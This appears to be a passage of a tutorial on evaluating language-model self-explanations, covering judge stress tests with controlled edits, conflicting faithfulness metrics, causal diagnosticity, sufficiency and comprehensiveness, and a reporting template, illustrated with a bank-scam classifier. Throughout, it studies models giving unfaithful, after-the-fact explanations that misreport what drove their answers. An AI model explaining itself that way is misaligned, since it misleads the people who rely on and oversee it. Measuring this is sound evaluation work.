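
Suppose that in the self-classifying variant, earlier tests have shown that the demand for instant action led the model to answer "scam". The original explanation mentions this demand, treats "suspended" and "update" as warning signs, and cites the help page for the bank's policy on messages. In the table, semantic alignment refers only to how the explanation interprets the words in the message.

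| Edit | Should fall | Should stay the same | May change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Swap the citation:* cite the page on choosing a PIN | Support, source reliance | Semantic alignment, faithfulness, clarity | Plausibility |
| *Reverse the reading:* call "suspended" and "update" signs of routine security | Semantic alignment | Support, perceived grounding | Faithfulness, plausibility, appropriateness |
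| *Remove the true driver:* name the threat of losing access instead of the demand | Faithfulness | Support, semantic alignment, perceived grounding | Plausibility |
| *Worsen the prose:* keep every claim but make the sentences clumsy | Clarity | Support, source reliance, semantic alignment, faithfulness | Plausibility, appropriateness |

Replacing the true driver with another cue is better than removing it, because deleting it would leave the explanation with fewer references to the message, and perceived grounding might then fall for a legitimate reason.

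The evaluator applies each edit to many explanations and records how often each score falls. Scoring the unedited explanations a second time shows how often scores fall by chance. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Edit | Support fell | Semantic alignment fell | Faithfulness fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Citation swapped | **91%** | 6% | 7% |
| Reading reversed | 5% | **48%** | 30% |
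| True driver removed | 4% | 7% | **15%** |
| Prose worsened | 6% | 44% | 39% |

Here the support score works well. The semantic alignment score falls almost as often for clumsy prose as for a reversed reading, so it partly measures style. The faithfulness score is worse, because clumsy prose lowers it far more often than removing the true driver does. It also falls for 30% of reversed readings, but that isn't necessarily a fault, since the edited explanation also misreports how the misread words affected the answer.

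Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, ran a similar test on seven judges. They made small edits to seven aspects of a text's meaning. They also made five kinds of control edit that changed only its style. Human annotators established which way each change in meaning should move the verdict. The researchers used three separate model families to write the edits, check them and judge the results, a sensible precaution against a judge favouring its own family's writing.

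At a setting where the judges were stable on the control edits, they scored 0.945 for stability but only 0.319 for responding to changes in meaning, so an evaluator who tested only for stability would have approved them. The judges tended to notice when a claim covered more cases but largely missed when a claim became more certain.

### Two faithfulness metrics that often disagree

Metrics that are supposed to measure the same property don't always agree either. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* applied two faithfulness metrics to the same explanations:

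- *The LExT faithfulness score*, which Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues proposed in *LExT* (2025), averages three checks. One is whether the explanation can answer questions that a model wrote from it. Another is whether the tested model changes its answer after reading a version rewritten to support a different answer. The last is whether the model recognizes that it lacks information when important words are missing.
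- *The counterfactual check*, adapted from work by Madsen and colleagues (2024), is the test described earlier, which an explanation passes if editing it switches the model's answer.

On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the metrics gave opposite results for 48% of explanations, averaged over four models. Across all six datasets, the figure was 50%. The published counts cover only the disagreements, but Cohen's kappa for ECQA can't exceed about 0.07 however the agreements divide between "faithful" and "unfaithful". The metrics therefore agreed little more than chance would predict. The low agreement is surprising because one of the three LExT checks is very similar to the counterfactual check.

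Some of the disagreement may come from the cut-off. LExT produces a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted an explanation as faithful if its score reached the 75th percentile for its model and dataset, so only about a quarter should have passed. For Llama 3.3 70B on ECQA, at least 42% passed, which is possible only if many explanations scored exactly at the cut-off. With a slightly higher cut-off, all of those explanations would have counted as unfaithful.

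The researchers also used models' most faithful explanations as examples in prompts, and found that the choice of metric can greatly affect accuracy. For Mistral 7B on maths problems, choosing examples by the LExT score lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points compared with choosing at random, while choosing them by the counterfactual check lowered it by about 40 points. These results don't show which metric measures faithfulness better, because a faithful account of bad reasoning may be a poor example.

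The researchers recommend treating such disagreement as measurement uncertainty. An evaluator should first run each metric twice on the same explanations. If each metric's results barely change between runs, the metrics probably disagree because they measure different things, as Young's three classifiers did when they counted acknowledged cues.

### Ranking metrics by a known answer

To find out which metric is better, an evaluator needs explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) produces them by editing facts stored in a model. In one copy of the model, the capital of France becomes Berlin, and in another it becomes London. Both copies should now answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful for the first copy and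 unfaithful for the second.

The paper calls a metric's success at telling such explanations apart its *causal diagnosticity*. In its simplest form, this is

$$\text{diagnosticity} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Guessing would score 0.5. Earlier researchers compared real word-importance scores with random ones, but a random prose explanation is harder to write.

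The method also lets evaluators supply the new knowledge in the prompt, so they don't need access to the model's parameters. For example, an evaluator could tell one copy of a model that the bank never asks for updates by message, and another that the customer has no account at that bank. Both should answer "scam", but for different reasons. The evaluator should choose a message that the model would otherwise call genuine. If the model would call it a scam anyway because of the message's urgent tone, neither explanation would be reliably faithful.

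The result also depends on whether the edit worked. If the model still relies on its old knowledge, the supposedly faithful explanation is wrong. In some tasks, one explanation can be true of both copies, so the evaluator has to check the pairs. A metric that handles simple facts well may still miss subtler influences, such as a professor's suggestion, so high diagnosticity is a minimum requirement.

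### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and the choices behind a metric

Two metrics can conflict even if both work exactly as intended. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace such conflicts to three choices:

- *comparison:* which altered inputs the evaluator compares with the original;
- *assessment:* which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour;
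- *aggregation:* how the evaluator combines the results, for example as an average or a correlation.

They rewrite eight existing criteria in these terms. Two of them, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, apply to explanations that select words from the input. Let $s$ be the model's probability for its original answer, $x$ the full input and $R$ the selected words:

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R) \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

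Sufficiency is better when low, meaning the selected words alone keep the probability high, while comprehensiveness is better when high, meaning that removing those words lowers the probability.

Shanklin and colleagues construct an example in which the two criteria rank explanations in opposite orders. The table shows their numbers as probabilities and adds cues from the bank message for illustration. With all the cues present, the probability of "scam" is 1.

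| Cues in the explanation | Probability with only these cues | Sufficiency | Probability without these cues | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Suspended" and "update" | 0.35 | **0.65** | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| "Update" and the threat | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | **0.95** |

"Suspended" and "update" score better on sufficiency, while "update" and the threat score better on comprehensiveness. Both results are valid because sufficiency tests whether the cues are enough to produce the answer, and comprehensiveness tests whether the answer depends on them. The evaluator has to decide which of these two claims readers will take from the explanation.

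Shanklin and colleagues argue that this decision should depend on what the explanation is for. US lenders, for example, must tell applicants the principal reasons for refusing them credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a method from the same family as SHAP.

Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points to each of the two joint factors, so a notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either joint factor would lower the score by the full 4 points. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

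Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone isn't always better. If either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice.

Their account explains conflicts between exact formulas well, but some disagreements, such as those caused by tied scores at a cut-off, reflect a flaw in the measurement rather than a legitimate difference. The account also covers only selected words and importance scores. With free text, the evaluator first has to decide what the explanation claims. For example, "Urgent demands are a common scam tactic" could mean that the demand drove the model's answer, or only that such demands are suspicious.

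### Whether these tests suit self-explanations

Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to choose the right test for each use. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing faithfulness tests aren't suitable for self-explanations, for three main reasons. A model can give different answers to the same prompt. A trivial edit, such as removing a comma, can change its answer. It may also rely on what it learned in training instead of the input, for example by still predicting a sentiment after every emotional word has been removed.

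The tests are still worth using despite the first two problems, but they need better controls. An evaluator can run each prompt several times and, as in hint tests, add a neutral control, such as removing a similar word that the explanation doesn't mention.

The third objection is weaker than it looks. The paper itself accepts that if an explanation credits certain words and the answer stays the same when they are removed, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. The test is meant to find such evidence. The evidence isn't conclusive, because another cue may be enough to produce the same answer.

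The paper proposes paying more attention to whether explanations help people act. It also says that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so its proposal still requires a way to test faithfulness.

### When plausibility and faithfulness move apart

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, provide a useful test of separation. They gave two small models inputs in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The models had to answer, copy the words they had relied on, and explain the answer either in the input language or in English. Three measures covered the copied words:

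- *span agreement* is their overlap with the words that people selected (an F1 score);
- *comprehensiveness* is how often the answer changes without them;
- *sufficiency* is how often the answer stays the same with only those words, so here a *higher* value is better.

When the explanation was in English instead of the input language, comprehensiveness fell in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, while span agreement rose in 16. Accuracy hardly changed. For Qwen2.5-7B on Hindi sentence comparisons, comprehensiveness fell from 0.72 to 0.46 and span agreement rose from 0.42 to 0.47.

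In one example, the model had to judge whether a woman used an umbrella because of the rain. When explaining in Hindi, it copied the words for "it was raining" and "took an umbrella", and masking them changed its answer. When explaining in English, it copied only the words about rain, and masking them did not change its answer.

Banerjee and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness. The measures clearly can move in opposite directions, but the trade-off is less certain. Span agreement correlated at 0.67 with people's ratings of how convincing the explanations were, but it isn't a direct measure of plausibility. On hate speech, span agreement rose in only half of the combinations.

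Sufficiency, which is also supposed to measure faithfulness, rose in all 24 combinations. Banerjee and colleagues interpret the rise in sufficiency and the fall in comprehensiveness as a sign that the model is justifying its answer after the fact. But both changes would also happen if the English instruction made the answers less sensitive to missing words. Masking the same number of random words in each condition would help distinguish these possibilities.

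### What a combined score conceals

Since the properties can move apart, combining them loses information. LExT combines plausibility $P$ and faithfulness $F$ into one "trustworthiness" score:

$$T = \frac{P+F}{2} - \frac{(P-F)^2}{2(P+F)} = \frac{2PF}{P+F}$$

This combined score is the harmonic mean of plausibility and faithfulness, as in F1, so a low value for either pulls it down. But it doesn't show which one is lower. An explanation with a plausibility of 0.9 and a faithfulness of 0.3 scores 0.45, and so does one with the values reversed, even though the first is much more likely to mislead someone because it is convincing but unfaithful.

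The components have other problems. LExT's plausibility score doesn't use human ratings. It averages *correctness*, which is mainly similarity to an expert's explanation, and *consistency*, which is 1 minus the variance of similarity scores across repeated or reworded prompts. Such variances are small. In an example from Shailya and colleagues, a model's explanation degenerates into nonsense and its similarity falls from 0.87 to 0.32. Even if a model's scores were split evenly between those two values, the variance would be only about 0.07, and consistency would be 0.93.

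All six models tested had a consistency of at least 0.96 on both medical datasets, which raised every plausibility score. On one dataset, Meditron's plausibility was 0.66 even though its correctness was only 0.33.

The published faithfulness scores also don't match their description, which says they average the three checks covered earlier. In 11 of 12 cases, they equal the average of only two, leaving out the check that uses questions about the explanation. Including it would lower Llama 3's faithfulness score on one dataset from 0.58 to 0.46, and its combined score from 0.66 to 0.57. Readers can find this discrepancy only because Shailya and colleagues published the separate scores.

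If an evaluator needs a single decision, such as whether a bank may use a system, setting a minimum score for each important property is safer, because a high score for plausibility then can't make up for poor support.

### A reporting template

A report on explanations should give each property its own line. *LLJ Cards* (2026) sets out best practices for using language models as judges. The template below is for explanations, and also covers human ratings and tests that rerun the model. It contains invented results for the self-classifying variant.

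| Property and result | Reference | Judge | Error rates or agreement | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Support:* 84% of cited statements | Dated copies of the cited pages | Verifier, with version and prompt | Accepts 12% of unsupported statements and rejects 9% of supported ones | 600 statements, 200 with gold labels |
| *Source reliance:* 61% of statements changed | The model's output after one detail on the page changed | Program that compares the details | Wrong in 2% of hand-checked cases | 120 statements |
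| *Perceived grounding:* 4.1 out of 5 | The message | Five customers per explanation | Alpha 0.62 | 100 explanations |
| *Semantic alignment:* 91% of readings | The whole help page and the model's verdict | Language model, with version and prompt | Accepts 15% of reversed readings and rejects 6% of correct ones | 300 readings, 100 with gold labels |
| *Faithfulness:* 46% of influential cues acknowledged | Changes in the model's answer when a cue was added | Language model that knows the cue | Accepts 10% of omissions and rejects 8% of acknowledgements | 80 influenced answers out of 400 |
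| *Plausibility:* 3.9 out of 5 | None, because the rater's opinion is the measurement | Five other customers per explanation | Alpha 0.41 | 100 explanations |
| *Appropriateness:* 3.2 out of 5 | The correct answer and the customer's situation | Three fraud advisers per explanation | Alpha 0.55 | 100 explanations |

Each result also needs a confidence interval. For faithfulness, the evaluator should state what was compared, how it was assessed and how the results were aggregated, and should report each metric, such as an acknowledgement rate or a Normalized Simulatability Gain, on its own line.

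The results of the controlled edits and the correlations between scores belong in an appendix. If the evaluator didn't test a property, its line should read "not tested", so that readers don't assume a good score on another property covers it.
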